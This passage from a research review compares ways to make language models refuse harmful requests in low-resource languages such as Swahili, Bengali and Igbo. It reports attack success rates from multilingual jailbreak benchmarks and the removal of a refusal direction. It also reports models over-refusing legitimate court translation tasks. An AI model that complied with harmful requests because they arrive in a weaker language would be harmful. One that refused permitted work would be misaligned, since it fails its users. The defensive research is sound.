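| Korean | 0.29 | 50 | 0.69 | 21 |
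| Bengali | 0.04 | 55 | 0.14 | 69 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57 | 0.20 | 98 |

The languages with the smallest gaps have the highest ASRs, but the relationship is only approximate. For example, Llama's gaps in Chinese and Korean are similar, but its ASR is more than twice as high in Korean.

Multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO) trains the model until the gap in each target language approaches the English one:

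L = (β RG_target − RG_English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖²

The constant β scales the target gap, which stays fixed because the English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model. DPO has no fixed target and keeps rewarding a wider gap on every pair, including badly translated ones. The second term protects the model's English by holding the activation h at the end of each English request close to its original value h_ref.

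MPO still needs replies in the target languages, but not many. Zhao and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 100 English pairs into six languages, giving 700 pairs including the originals, and trained models with nine other methods on the same 700. The table shows some of the attack success rates (ASRs) on MultiJail, in percent. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one objective.

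| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali | Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | Gemma-2-9B, Bengali | Gemma-2-9B, Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 49.5 | 37.8 | 20.3 | 14.6 |
| SFT | 31.8 | 39.4 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 37.1 | 23.8 | 13.3 |
| ORPO | 18.7 | 21.3 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| MPO | 12.4 | 10.8 | 16.5 | 7.9 |

MPO did best in both languages, though its lead over ORPO in Bengali on Gemma is under a point. Bengali and Swahili were both in the training data, so these figures don't show whether the effect extends to other languages.

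### Pulling translations of a request together

MPO compares the probabilities of replies. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, instead work on how the model represents the request, so they need no replies outside English. They reason that if a model represents a Pashto request the same way as the English original, it should also answer it the same way.

Training combines two losses. The first is ordinary DPO (or SFT) on English pairs. For the second, the model reads the same request in ten languages. The procedure takes the activation at the last token in each language, passes it through a small linear map that it trains along with the model, and scales the result to length 1. The ten resulting vectors become the columns of a matrix, whose singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main axes. If all ten vectors lie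 on one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The multilingual consistency loss rewards that outcome:

L_cons = −log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / (exp(σ₁/τ) + … + exp(σ₁₀/τ)) ]

L_total = L_English + λ L_cons

Two languages are enough to see how this behaves. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of c between 0 and 1, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). With the temperature τ at 0.2, the loss is:

| Cosine | σ₁ | σ₂ | Loss |
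| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.001 |

The loss has a strong effect while the vectors are at right angles but very little by a cosine of 0.6, which leaves room for the languages to differ. Bu and colleagues also tried a stricter loss that penalises every shortfall in cosine between every pair of languages. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average safety rate, the share of replies judged safe, from 95.9% to 98.1%. But accuracy on a 14-language version of MMLU fell from 55.2% before training to 45.9%, compared with 52.7% for the softer loss.

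The training set had 2,835 English requests with a safe and an unsafe reply to each, and GPT-4o translated only the requests. The table gives safety rates in percent for the three weakest languages, so higher is better:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | Qwen2.5-7B, Pashto | Qwen2.5-7B, Kurdish | Gemma-2-9B, Swahili | Gemma-2-9B, Pashto | Gemma-2-9B, Kurdish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
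| Before training | 6.1 | 21.1 | 12.2 | 94.4 | 41.1 | 18.9 |
| English DPO | 7.2 | 30.0 | 17.2 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 16.6 |
| MPO | 4.4 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 76.7 | 70.6 | 42.2 |
| English DPO with consistency loss | 92.8 | 91.1 | 97.2 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

English DPO barely changed the results in these languages, but adding the consistency loss brought them level with English. The gain extended to five MultiJail languages outside the training set, where Qwen's average ASR fell from 8.1% to 0.5%, compared with 3.6% under English DPO alone. This was an easier test than Pashto or Kurdish, because Javanese was the only low-resource language among the five and Qwen complied with only 10.2% of harmful Javanese requests before training.

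The comparison with English DPO is also uneven, because that baseline's training included no Pashto. The comparison lacks a run of DPO on pairs translated into all ten languages. MPO did use translated replies in every language, and Bu and colleagues note that it may have done worse than in its original study because of differences in data quality.

A more serious doubt is that the model may have learned to treat any Pashto text as it treats a harmful English question, which could satisfy both losses. The loss that moves the Pashto version of a request close to the English version doesn't depend on whether the request is harmful, and every request in this training set came from a safety dataset and had a safe reply as the preferred one.

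Two of the study's observations are consistent with over-refusal in low-resource languages. After training, the model often answered requests in these languages in English, and Bu and colleagues describe it as blocking harmful queries because it is unsure what they mean. They also retrained Qwen on deliberately damaged translations, in which 30% of the sentences were cut short or had irrelevant text inserted. The average safety rate was 96.6%, slightly higher than with clean translations, while accuracy on the multilingual MMLU fell to 45.8%. Bu and colleagues take the stable safety rate as a sign that safety is a high-level property that survives noise, but the rate would also stay high if the model had come to refuse nearly everything in those languages. Testing harmless requests in Pashto would help distinguish these explanations, but the study has no over-refusal test.

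### Reading harm where languages overlap most

Bu and colleagues applied their loss at the final layer. When they moved it to middle layers, the safety gain shrank but multilingual ability improved. That matches the pattern Kompella and Mahajan found across the layers of Sarvam-30B.

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this pattern by looking for the layer where activations depend most on a request's meaning and least on its language. It groups each layer's activations by language and, separately, by request, then computes a silhouette score for each grouping. The layer where the request score exceeds the language score by the most is called the semantic bottleneck. At that layer, the activations for a question about bombs lie close together in English, Swahili and Bengali, and away from those for a question about something else.

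The method then trains in two steps. First, with the model frozen, a small network with fewer than 0.2% as many parameters learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations at the bottleneck. Then the model itself trains on replies, with the small network's output as an extra input, so it can learn to refuse whenever that output is high, whatever the language of the request. The loss is a version of KTO, which is related to DPO but needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each reply instead of matched pairs.

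All training data was in English, Chinese and Korean, for LASA and for every method that Yang and colleagues compared it with. Swahili and Bengali are therefore unseen languages here. The table gives ASRs in percent:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili (MultiJail) | Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili (HarmBench) | Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali (HarmBench) | Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili (MultiJail) | Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili (HarmBench) | Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali (HarmBench) |
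| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 46 | 58 | 65 | 56 | 86 | 52 |
| SFT | 38 | 45 | 29 | 51 | 67 | 16 |
| DPO | 19 | 29 | 24 | 47 | 70 | 33 |
| KTO | 19 | 25 | 15 | 57 | 73 | 28 |
| ORPO | 28 | 23 | 15 | 45 | 56 | 14 |
| LASA | 8 | 16 | 17 | 13 | 25 | 16 |

KTO is the fairest comparison for LASA because it uses the same kind of loss without the harm signal. In Swahili, the weakest language, KTO left Qwen's ASR on HarmBench at 73%, while LASA brought it to 25%. LASA's advantage is uncertain in Bengali, the next weakest language. ORPO did slightly better than LASA there on HarmBench in both models, but LASA had the lowest ASR on MultiJail, at 5% in each model against 9% to 19% for the other methods.

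LASA is limited by how well the model understands the language. In the Qwen2.5 family, the small network's accuracy at spotting harmful Swahili requests rose with the model's Swahili MMLU score and then levelled off. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to this relationship with an R² of 0.988, but a curve with three adjustable constants will closely fit the few sizes of one model family anyway. If the model does not represent the harm at all in a language, the bottleneck contains no signal to read.

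### Learning from the model's own English answer

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to match a frozen copy of itself that has a more helpful prompt. The copy, called the teacher, receives a harmful request in (say) Bengali together with the English version, and is instructed to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The model being trained, the student, receives only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, using a KL divergence that penalises the student most for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Either the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy) generates the text on which the two are compared. No one has to write or translate a reply in any language, but the method needs good translations of the requests and a model that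 already refuses well in English.

Only a few tokens in a reply decide whether it refuses, so the loss weights each token by

w = (1 − H) × (1 − p)

where H is the teacher's uncertainty over its 32 likeliest tokens, scaled from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's first choice. If H is 0.1 and the student gives that token only 0.1, the weight is 0.81. If the student already gives it 0.9, the weight is 0.09. This helped a little, cutting the average on-policy ASR on MultiJail from 11.1% to 10.0% in Qwen-3-8B and from 3.3% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B.

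The teacher's input made a larger difference. When the teacher received both the English request and the instruction, Llama's average ASR fell from 21.2% to 2.0% and its multilingual MMLU score stayed at 48.2%. With the English request alone, the ASR was 7.0% and the MMLU score dropped to 30.3%. When the researchers gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead, the ASR was 11.6% and the MMLU score 18.6%. They suspect that the student learns a shortcut when it copies a teacher that already has the answer.

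The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Qin and colleagues trained the other methods on equal amounts of data, with GPT-4o writing the replies those methods need. These are the ASRs in percent on MultiJail in the two unseen low-resource languages:

| Method | Qwen-3-8B, Swahili | Qwen-3-8B, Javanese | Llama-3-8B, Swahili | Llama-3-8B, Javanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
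| Before training | 94.9 | 19.7 | 69.5 | 39.4 |
| SFT | 96.2 | 35.9 | 50.8 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 94.9 | 23.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 |
| ORPO | 95.2 | 21.0 | 77.5 | 1.3 |
| MPO | 72.4 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 22.2 |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 63.8 | 17.5 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 67.6 | 16.8 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

Self-distillation won clearly in Swahili on Llama. In Javanese on Llama, plain ORPO beat it.

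After SFT or DPO, Qwen-3-8B's attack success rate (ASR) in Swahili was still near 95%, probably mostly because the model writes Swahili poorly. Qin and colleagues count invalid replies, meaning unnatural or irrelevant text, as successful attacks. They report invalid and unsafe replies separately only for their own method, whose 63.8% off-policy ASR consisted of 57.1 points of invalid replies and 6.7 points of unsafe ones. Invalid replies likely make up most of the ASR for SFT and DPO too, because training on four other languages does little to improve a model's Swahili. Qwen-3-8B solved 31% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems in Swahili before training, compared with 84% in Spanish, and DPO raised the Swahili figure only to 34%.

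Off-policy self-distillation raised it to 42%. Some of the fall in Swahili ASR may therefore come from more readable replies rather than more refusals.

### Changing a small set of neurons

The methods so far update the whole model, but others locate the parts that carry refusal and change only those. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) looks for safety neurons, whose activations differ sharply between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons lowered the rate of harmful replies in several languages, but by very different amounts. The researchers attribute this variation to differences in overlap, because high-resource languages share many safety neurons with one another, while low-resource languages share few with any other language. Where a language uses mostly other neurons, amplifying the English ones strengthens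 an activation pattern that points in the wrong direction.

Their remedy is to rewrite the input weights of the safety neurons so that a harmful request in a low-resource language produces the activations that its English version would. The change ΔW minimises

‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ ‖ΔW‖²

X_low holds the layer's inputs for harmful low-resource requests, and D is their shortfall from the English activations. X_safe holds the inputs for harmless requests, so the second term discourages any effect on them. The third term keeps ΔW small, and a limit on its rank restricts it to a few directions. A formula gives the solution without a training run, using a modest number of translated requests without replies.

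Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation on a harmful request must rise by 3. If the harmful request has inputs (1, 1) and a harmless one has (0, 1), changing the weights by (3, 0) raises the activation by 3 on the harmful request and leaves it unchanged on the harmless one. If the harmless inputs are (1, 0.9) instead, the exact solution is (−27, 30), which the third term rules out because it is so large. The edit must then correct the harmful request too little or raise the activation on the harmless one as well. Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B could be such a case, since Balani and Panda's classifier could barely separate harmful Amharic requests from harmless look-alikes.

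Liang and colleagues report large reductions in attack success rate (ASR) for low-resource languages in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, with a negligible effect on general reasoning. Soteria (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) edits a different part of the network, finding and adjusting the attention heads most responsible for harmful output in each language. It therefore relies on structure particular to each language, unlike the other methods, which use what languages have in common.

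Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that single neurons are too small a unit. They connect safety neurons in neighbouring layers into pathways. They keep a connection if the two neurons are active together much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, or if resetting the earlier neuron changes the later one. A language's shared pathways are those it has in common with English.

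To check that the shared safety pathways matter, the researchers replaced the activations along them with their averages on harmless requests. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the average ASR in nine languages other than English from 32.5% to 91.7% on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests. Doing the same to equally many randomly chosen connections left it at 32.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations along the shared pathways raised the ASR from 31.4% to 52.7%. These causal tests add to the evidence that refusals in other languages depend on pathways shared with English. Oddly, replacing the activations along all of Qwen's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised the ASR less, to 82.7%. The larger intervention may have damaged some replies too badly for them to be harmful.

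Miao and colleagues then fine-tuned only the parameters on these pathways, fewer than 1% of the total, with English as the anchor. In Gemma-2-9B, the attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili. Another method, which fine-tunes shared safety neurons without the connections, reached 4.1% in Bengali and 5.4% in Swahili, so including the connections made no difference in Bengali and lowered the rate by a further 2.5 points in Swahili.

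Miao and colleagues' figures for SFT, DPO, MPO and the other preference methods on Gemma match Zhao and colleagues' published figures to the second decimal place. Miao and colleagues evidently did not run these methods themselves, so the comparison does not hold data, settings and judging constant.

### Whether this transfers better than ordinary fine-tuning

MPO is the one method that most of these studies share, and the later ones reran it on their own data. That gives an independent check on the original claim that it beats DPO. The table gives ASRs in percent for Swahili on MultiJail:

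| Study | Model | Swahili in the training data | DPO | MPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | no | 19.0 | 28.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | no | 47.0 | 46.0 |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | no | 53.3 | 14.9 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | no | 97.5 | 56.5 |
| Bu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | for MPO only | 25.1 | 0.3 |

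MPO did much better than DPO in four of the six comparisons, about the same in one and worse in one. It probably transfers better on average, but its advantage depends on the data and the model. The same caution should apply to the newer methods, which have mostly been tested only by their developers.

The ASRs in the table also differ widely between studies. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B had a Swahili ASR on MultiJail of 30.8% in Bu and colleagues' experiments, 56% in Yang and colleagues' and 99.1% in Qin and colleagues', although all three used GPT-4o as the judge. The most likely reason is that they counted garbled replies differently.

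Bu and colleagues' own results for MPO suggest the same thing. The MPO-trained Qwen had an ASR of 0.3% in Swahili on MultiJail but a safety rate of only 4.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the judge also scores whether a reply follows the user's instructions. The two benchmarks use different requests, but a model that mostly wrote nonsense would produce both results. A method can therefore score very well or very badly in Swahili depending on how a study treats unreadable text.

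Changing the judge narrows the gaps between methods. Qin and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 to mark the same PKU-SafeRLHF replies that GPT-4o had marked. For Qwen-3-8B, the better version of self-distillation led the best competing method by 2.5 points with GPT-4o as judge and by 0.4 points with GPT-5.5. Improvements over the original model were still large with all three judges. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on more than 97% of replies, but they read machine translations into English, which can hide bad Swahili.

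The best evidence for tying languages together is LASA's result in Swahili, because the training data were equal, the language was unseen in training, and the KTO baseline differed only in the harm signal. Self-distillation was also tested with equal data on unseen languages, but some of its baselines were damaged models. SFT cut Llama-3-8B's multilingual MMLU score from 48.2% to 17.7%, a loss that a developer would notice and correct before comparing methods. The evidence for the consistency loss is weaker because its DPO baseline was trained only on English.

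None of these studies compared its method with ordinary fine-tuning on a wide range of languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that such training can extend refusal to many languages outside the training data, and they measured over-refusal throughout. The main results for MPO, the consistency loss, LASA and self-distillation cover attack success rates and general ability, on tests such as MMLU, but not over-refusal.

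Those tests would not detect a model that refuses ordinary questions because they sound alarming or are in Swahili. The risk differs between methods. LASA's harm detector and the sparse weight edit both use harmless requests as a contrast, which should help them target only harmful ones. MPO and the consistency loss were trained only on safety data, much like the refusal-only training that led to heavy over-refusal in Zbib and colleagues' Arabic experiments.

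## Safety prompts, their language, and tests against steering and fine-tuning

A business that rents a closed model can usually add a safety prompt but not apply steering or safety fine-tuning. The cheapest option is to write one prompt in English and use it for every user, whatever language they write in.

A safety prompt can fail for a user who writes in Igbo because the model doesn't understand the request well enough to apply the instruction. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked ten models to write English summaries of harmful requests. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 44.0% of the Swahili ones and 10.0% of the Igbo ones. Four closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, identified the goal of 90.8% of the Swahili requests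 and 73.5% of the Igbo ones. When one of these closed models complies with a harmful Swahili request, it has probably understood the request.

Translating the safety prompt as well puts the instruction itself into the weaker language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) gives indirect evidence of the effect. It tested long adversarial role-play prompts, which a model must follow in some detail before it produces anything harmful. Translating them into Bengali raised refusals by 27.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.1 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Replies that did not refuse were also less harmful outside English, with harmfulness scores of 51 compared with 73 in English for Llama, and 55 compared with 73 for Qwen. The paper attributes these results to the models following long role-play instructions less competently in other languages. A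 limit on reply length, which cut off more non-English text, may also account for some of the difference. A model with that weakness in following instructions would probably follow a long translated safety prompt less competently too.

Keeping the prompt in English avoids this problem but leaves the prompt and the request in different languages. Zheng and colleagues showed that safety prompts push queries towards refusal, but they did not test whether an English prompt pushes a Yoruba query as far as it pushes an English one.

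### Thinking in English, or translating first

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early remedy for unsafe replies in languages other than English. Its benchmark, XSafety, has 2,800 requests in each of ten languages, with translations that professional translators proofread. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of the English requests and to an average of 15.9% in the other nine languages. The researchers reasoned that safety training, most of it in English, might take effect if the model processed each request in English first. They therefore added an English instruction that doesn't mention harm: "Please think in English and then generate the response in the original language."

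They tried it on the three kinds of request they considered hardest (insults, crime, and ethics) in four languages. The table gives the share of unsafe replies in percent:

| Language | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 13.0 | 2.7 |
| Chinese | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| French | 15.4 | 8.1 |
| Japanese | 23.7 | 20.3 |
| Average | 16.8 | 9.7 |

The average fell by 42%, but the effect in Japanese was about 20 of 600 requests and could be chance. Wang, Tu and colleagues left out Bengali, where ChatGPT had done worst, with 37.4% unsafe replies. They also sent no harmless requests, so the instruction may have made the model more cautious about everything. ChatGPT judged the replies, and annotators agreed with 88.5% of its verdicts in a sample.

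GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and there seems to be no comparable test of this instruction on recent models. Qin and colleagues give a similar instruction to the teacher in their self-distillation method, but they use it to produce training signals. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and Ergen, 2025) compared system prompts across five languages and three models, and found that prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to give more robust results. It measured accuracy and consistency, not refusal.

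Nawal and colleagues tested a stricter version of the idea, in which the model receives only an English translation of the request. Their models can fetch web documents. The user sends a harmful request with a link to a document that would help with it, and an English system prompt tells the model to judge whether the request is appropriate and safe before fetching anything. The fetch rate measures how often the model disregards this instruction. It differs from the ASR because a model can fetch the document and still refuse to help.

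Over all ten models, the fetch rate on harmful requests was 46.9% in English and averaged 67.4% in six other languages. The researchers ran the translation test on the four closed models. In the table, the last two columns give the share of requests for which the model both fetched the document and gave a harmful answer. All figures are in percent:

| Original language | Fetched, untranslated | Fetched, translated into English | Harmful answer, untranslated | Harmful answer, translated into English |
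| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 39.1 | | 17.7 | |
| Chinese | 44.0 | 45.6 | 30.1 | 25.2 |
| Hindi | 43.4 | 42.1 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Swahili | 55.0 | 42.7 | 36.6 | 22.7 |
| Igbo | 73.3 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 29.5 |

Nawal and colleagues conclude that translating first does not bring any of the languages down to the English figures. But translation closed about two-thirds of the gap with English in fetch rates for Igbo and three-quarters for Swahili. It did almost nothing to fetch rates in Chinese and Hindi, where the gap was already small. A developer who serves Igbo speakers through a closed model would gain a lot from this step. The remaining difference may come from the translations, since a translator can soften or blur the harmful part and the model never sees the original.

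### English or translated safety instructions

In the same study, a system prompt in the user's language worked worse than an English one. When Nawal and colleagues translated the system prompt and the description of the fetching tool into the language of the request, the four closed models fetched more documents for harmful requests in every language tested. The rate rose from 41.7% to 47.5% in Chinese, from 26.7% to 37.9% in Hindi, from 41.7% to 52.9% in Swahili and from 52.7% to 64.9% in Igbo.

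Safety training that is mostly in English could explain this, if a model has learned to give English safety instructions more weight. But the system prompt also introduces the model as a helpful assistant that can retrieve web content, so a version that the model reads more naturally might simply make it readier to use the tool. Results on harmless requests would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers report the translated version only for harmful ones. They also translated the prompt and the tool description together, so the effect could come from either.

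Harmless requests were also tested with the English prompt. The closed models fetched documents for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo, while the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. If declining to fetch counts as a refusal, refusal selectivity fell from 56.5 points in English to 22.0 in Igbo. The models therefore applied the safety instruction less well in Igbo, rather than just calling the tool more often for every kind of request.

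A stronger English warning may not help much. The researchers added the official Llama-2 safety prompt, which Zheng and colleagues had tested in chat, to the system prompts of the four small models. The average fetch rate on harmful requests fell only from 67.7% to 62.1%, and in Qwen2.5-3B it rose from 67.2% to 82.4%. The researchers do not break these results down by language.

The language of the reply also matters. In another experiment, the request was in English, the document was in another language, and the instructions told the model to answer in either English or the document's language. Among cases where the closed models fetched the document under both instructions, 50.3% of answers were harmful when the model had to reply in English, compared with 57.4% when it had to reply in the document's language. The increase was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi together and only 1.4 for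 Igbo and Swahili. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model had to reply in English. Requiring English replies would reduce harm somewhat but make the language less consistent.

For small models, harm rates are a poor guide to whether an instruction is working. When the four small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, an automated audit classed only 40.0% of their non-harmful answers as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either cited the language as the reason for not answering or were unusable. In Igbo and Swahili, genuine refusals made up 17.9% of non-harmful answers.

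The evidence differs in a setting where refusals are unwanted. Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarise rulings, and the models sometimes refuse when the rulings describe violent and sexual crimes. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built 5,200 such tasks in German, French, Italian and English. They tried system prompts describing the model's job, in all four languages, on Llama-3.3-70B. The best prompt roughly halved the refusal rate, and refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the request.

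Here a matching system prompt brought the model closer to what its operator wanted, while in the experiments on fetching documents it took the model further away. A prompt in the user's language may make a model more willing to do the task, which would explain both results, but this is a guess from two very different settings. The court result is also preliminary. The researchers ran each system prompt once on 500 tasks, half of them chosen because Llama had refused or added a warning before. Random sampling accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the model's behaviour, so Llama would have done some of those tasks without a refusal or warning on a second try anyway.

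Their evidence on the user's instruction is firmer because it covers the full set of tasks, with three runs each. Writing the instruction in the language of the sensitive text, rather than the language of the requested output, multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 in Llama and 2.6 in GPT-OSS-20B. Matching languages can evidently raise or lower refusal, depending on which parts of the input match.

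Safety instructions can have opposite effects in two languages. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) simulated groups of ten conversing agents and varied how many had safety instructions. As that number rose, harmful group behaviour decreased in English and increased in Japanese, on an index that combines several kinds of bad conduct. The English benefit appeared in all three model families tested, but the Japanese reversal did not appear in all three. The index measures how agents in a group treat one another, so it is weak evidence of whether a single model refuses a harmful request. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested refusal more directly, comparing simple defences on HarmBench and AdvBench requests in ten languages and six models. Which defences worked depended on the language and the model.

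### Translating one part of a request

Translating a whole request changes the language of all its parts at once. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead split each harmful request into the part that names what the assistant should produce and the part that names the harmful activity. They varied the language of each part independently between English, Chinese and Spanish, which gave nine versions of every request, and kept the connecting words in English. Only 190 of the 300 harmful requests they sampled passed their checks in all nine versions. Those 190 include no copyright requests and only three about chemical or biological harm.

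The main comparison is between two partly translated versions of a request. In one, the harmful activity is in English and the rest is in another language, such as Spanish. In the other, only the harmful activity is in Spanish. The table gives the difference in refusal rates in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive number means the model refused more often when the harmful activity was in English.

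| Model | Refusal, all English (%) | Spanish | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | 5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | 97.4 | 5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | 1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4 | 13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

Mistral's Spanish result is the only clear one. Mistral refused 28 of the 190 requests only when the harmful activity was in English and two only when it was in Spanish, a net difference of 26 requests (13.7%). This difference remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, while the 5.3-point differences for Gemini and DeepSeek did not. However, Zhou and colleagues added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results, so the Mistral result still needs to be repeated on new requests.

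GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in each of the nine versions, which left almost no room for a difference between them. The main judge found only five harmful answers among 2,691 replies. Chinese and Spanish are both high-resource languages, so these results don't show how the model would handle mixtures with Amharic or Hausa.

The positive differences are consistent with models detecting harm best in English, but the amount of translated text also differs. In Chinese, the harmful activity averaged 14.3 characters and the other part about five or six. A longer stretch of Chinese may weaken refusal regardless of its content.

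The study used the same neutral English sentence as its system prompt throughout, so it does not test translated safety prompts. Its design could be adapted to do so by pairing a safety prompt with a request, each in either English or the user's language. Comparing the four combinations would show whether the language of the prompt, the language of the request or a mismatch between them weakens refusal. Nawal and colleagues' experiments cover all but the translated prompt with an English request.

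### Tests that run more than one control

Wuhrmann and colleagues tested prompting and removal of the refusal direction in the same four languages. Removal cut Llama-3.3-70B's refusals on the court tasks from 6.8% to 0%, and warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%, while the best system prompt only halved refusals. The edited model also became much more likely to comply with harmful requests, so the researchers keep it behind the court's access controls and do not release it. This comparison shows that removing the direction reduces refusals more than prompting does. It can't show whether steering or a safety prompt is better at adding missing refusals, because that requires catching harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

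The one study that compares prompting, steering and DPO in several languages is about factual answers rather than refusal. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) notes that a model's answer can depend on the language of the question, for example when a public figure has two nationalities. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions the way it answers them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

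The prompt told the model to take the perspective of someone from the relevant country. Steering added a direction computed from pairs of answers, one typical of English and one of the other language. DPO trained a small set of extra weights on the same pairs. The table gives the distance between the model's answers and those it gives in the target language (0 means identical), for the set of pairs with the most consistent results. The last column gives results from a transfer test with 50 questions per country about customs and everyday choices, as the share where the model picked the local option over the one typical of the English-speaking world.

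| Method | Bulgarian | German | Spanish | Local option chosen (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.466 | 32.7 |
| Prompt | 0.490 | 0.396 | 0.411 | 86.0 |
| Steering | 0.504 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 33.3 |
| DPO | 0.501 | 0.458 | 0.462 | 32.7 |

All three methods moved the factual answers in the intended direction, but only the prompt changed the choices in the transfer test. Manev also tested the methods on ordinary facts that needed no correction. DPO disturbed these least, prompting did so only slightly, and steering did the most damage. At one steering setting, the Bulgarian direction made the answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, and the Spanish direction made them worse for 234 and better for 58.

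The transfer result is only weak evidence about refusal. Every question was in English, so the study does not show whether an English instruction controls replies to questions in Bulgarian. The transfer test also favours the prompt, because an instruction to take a German perspective covers German customs directly, whereas steering and DPO learned only from pairs of facts. A refusal direction affects refusals of harmful requests in general, so there is less reason to expect it to fail outside the examples used to find it.

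The side effects are more relevant. Manev added the same direction to every question, and this kind of ungated steering also caused the most over-refusal in the experiments on low-resource languages. But wrong answers about nationality and needless refusals are different kinds of damage, and a method may rank differently on each.

For refusal, researchers have mostly compared steering methods with each other and fine-tuning methods with each other. Faruna compared the clamp for African languages only with the unsteered model, and left comparisons with translation and prompts in the target language to future work. Faruna also says a direct comparison with retraining was impossible without training data in those languages.

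Comparing separate studies doesn't fill the gap. Gemma-2-9B in Swahili offers about the best comparison, because Aziz and colleagues' gate and MPO started from nearly the same failure rate there. The gate seems to do better, but the two studies used different requests and judges, and such differences can outweigh the effect of a method. Neither study tested a safety prompt.

No published study appears to compare a safety prompt, steering and safety fine-tuning for refusal on the same model and languages. For low-resource languages, there are also no comparisons of a safety prompt with steering, or of steering with fine-tuning. No study seems to compare an English safety prompt with its translation in ordinary chat and count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Combinations of these methods are also untested, so a developer can't tell whether a safety prompt still helps after multilingual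 fine-tuning or only adds needless refusals.

The prompting comparisons would be easy to run. Aziz and colleagues already have harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages, along with refusal rates with and without steering for the six low-resource ones. Adding a safety prompt as a baseline would take one English text, its 22 translations and another run of the same models.
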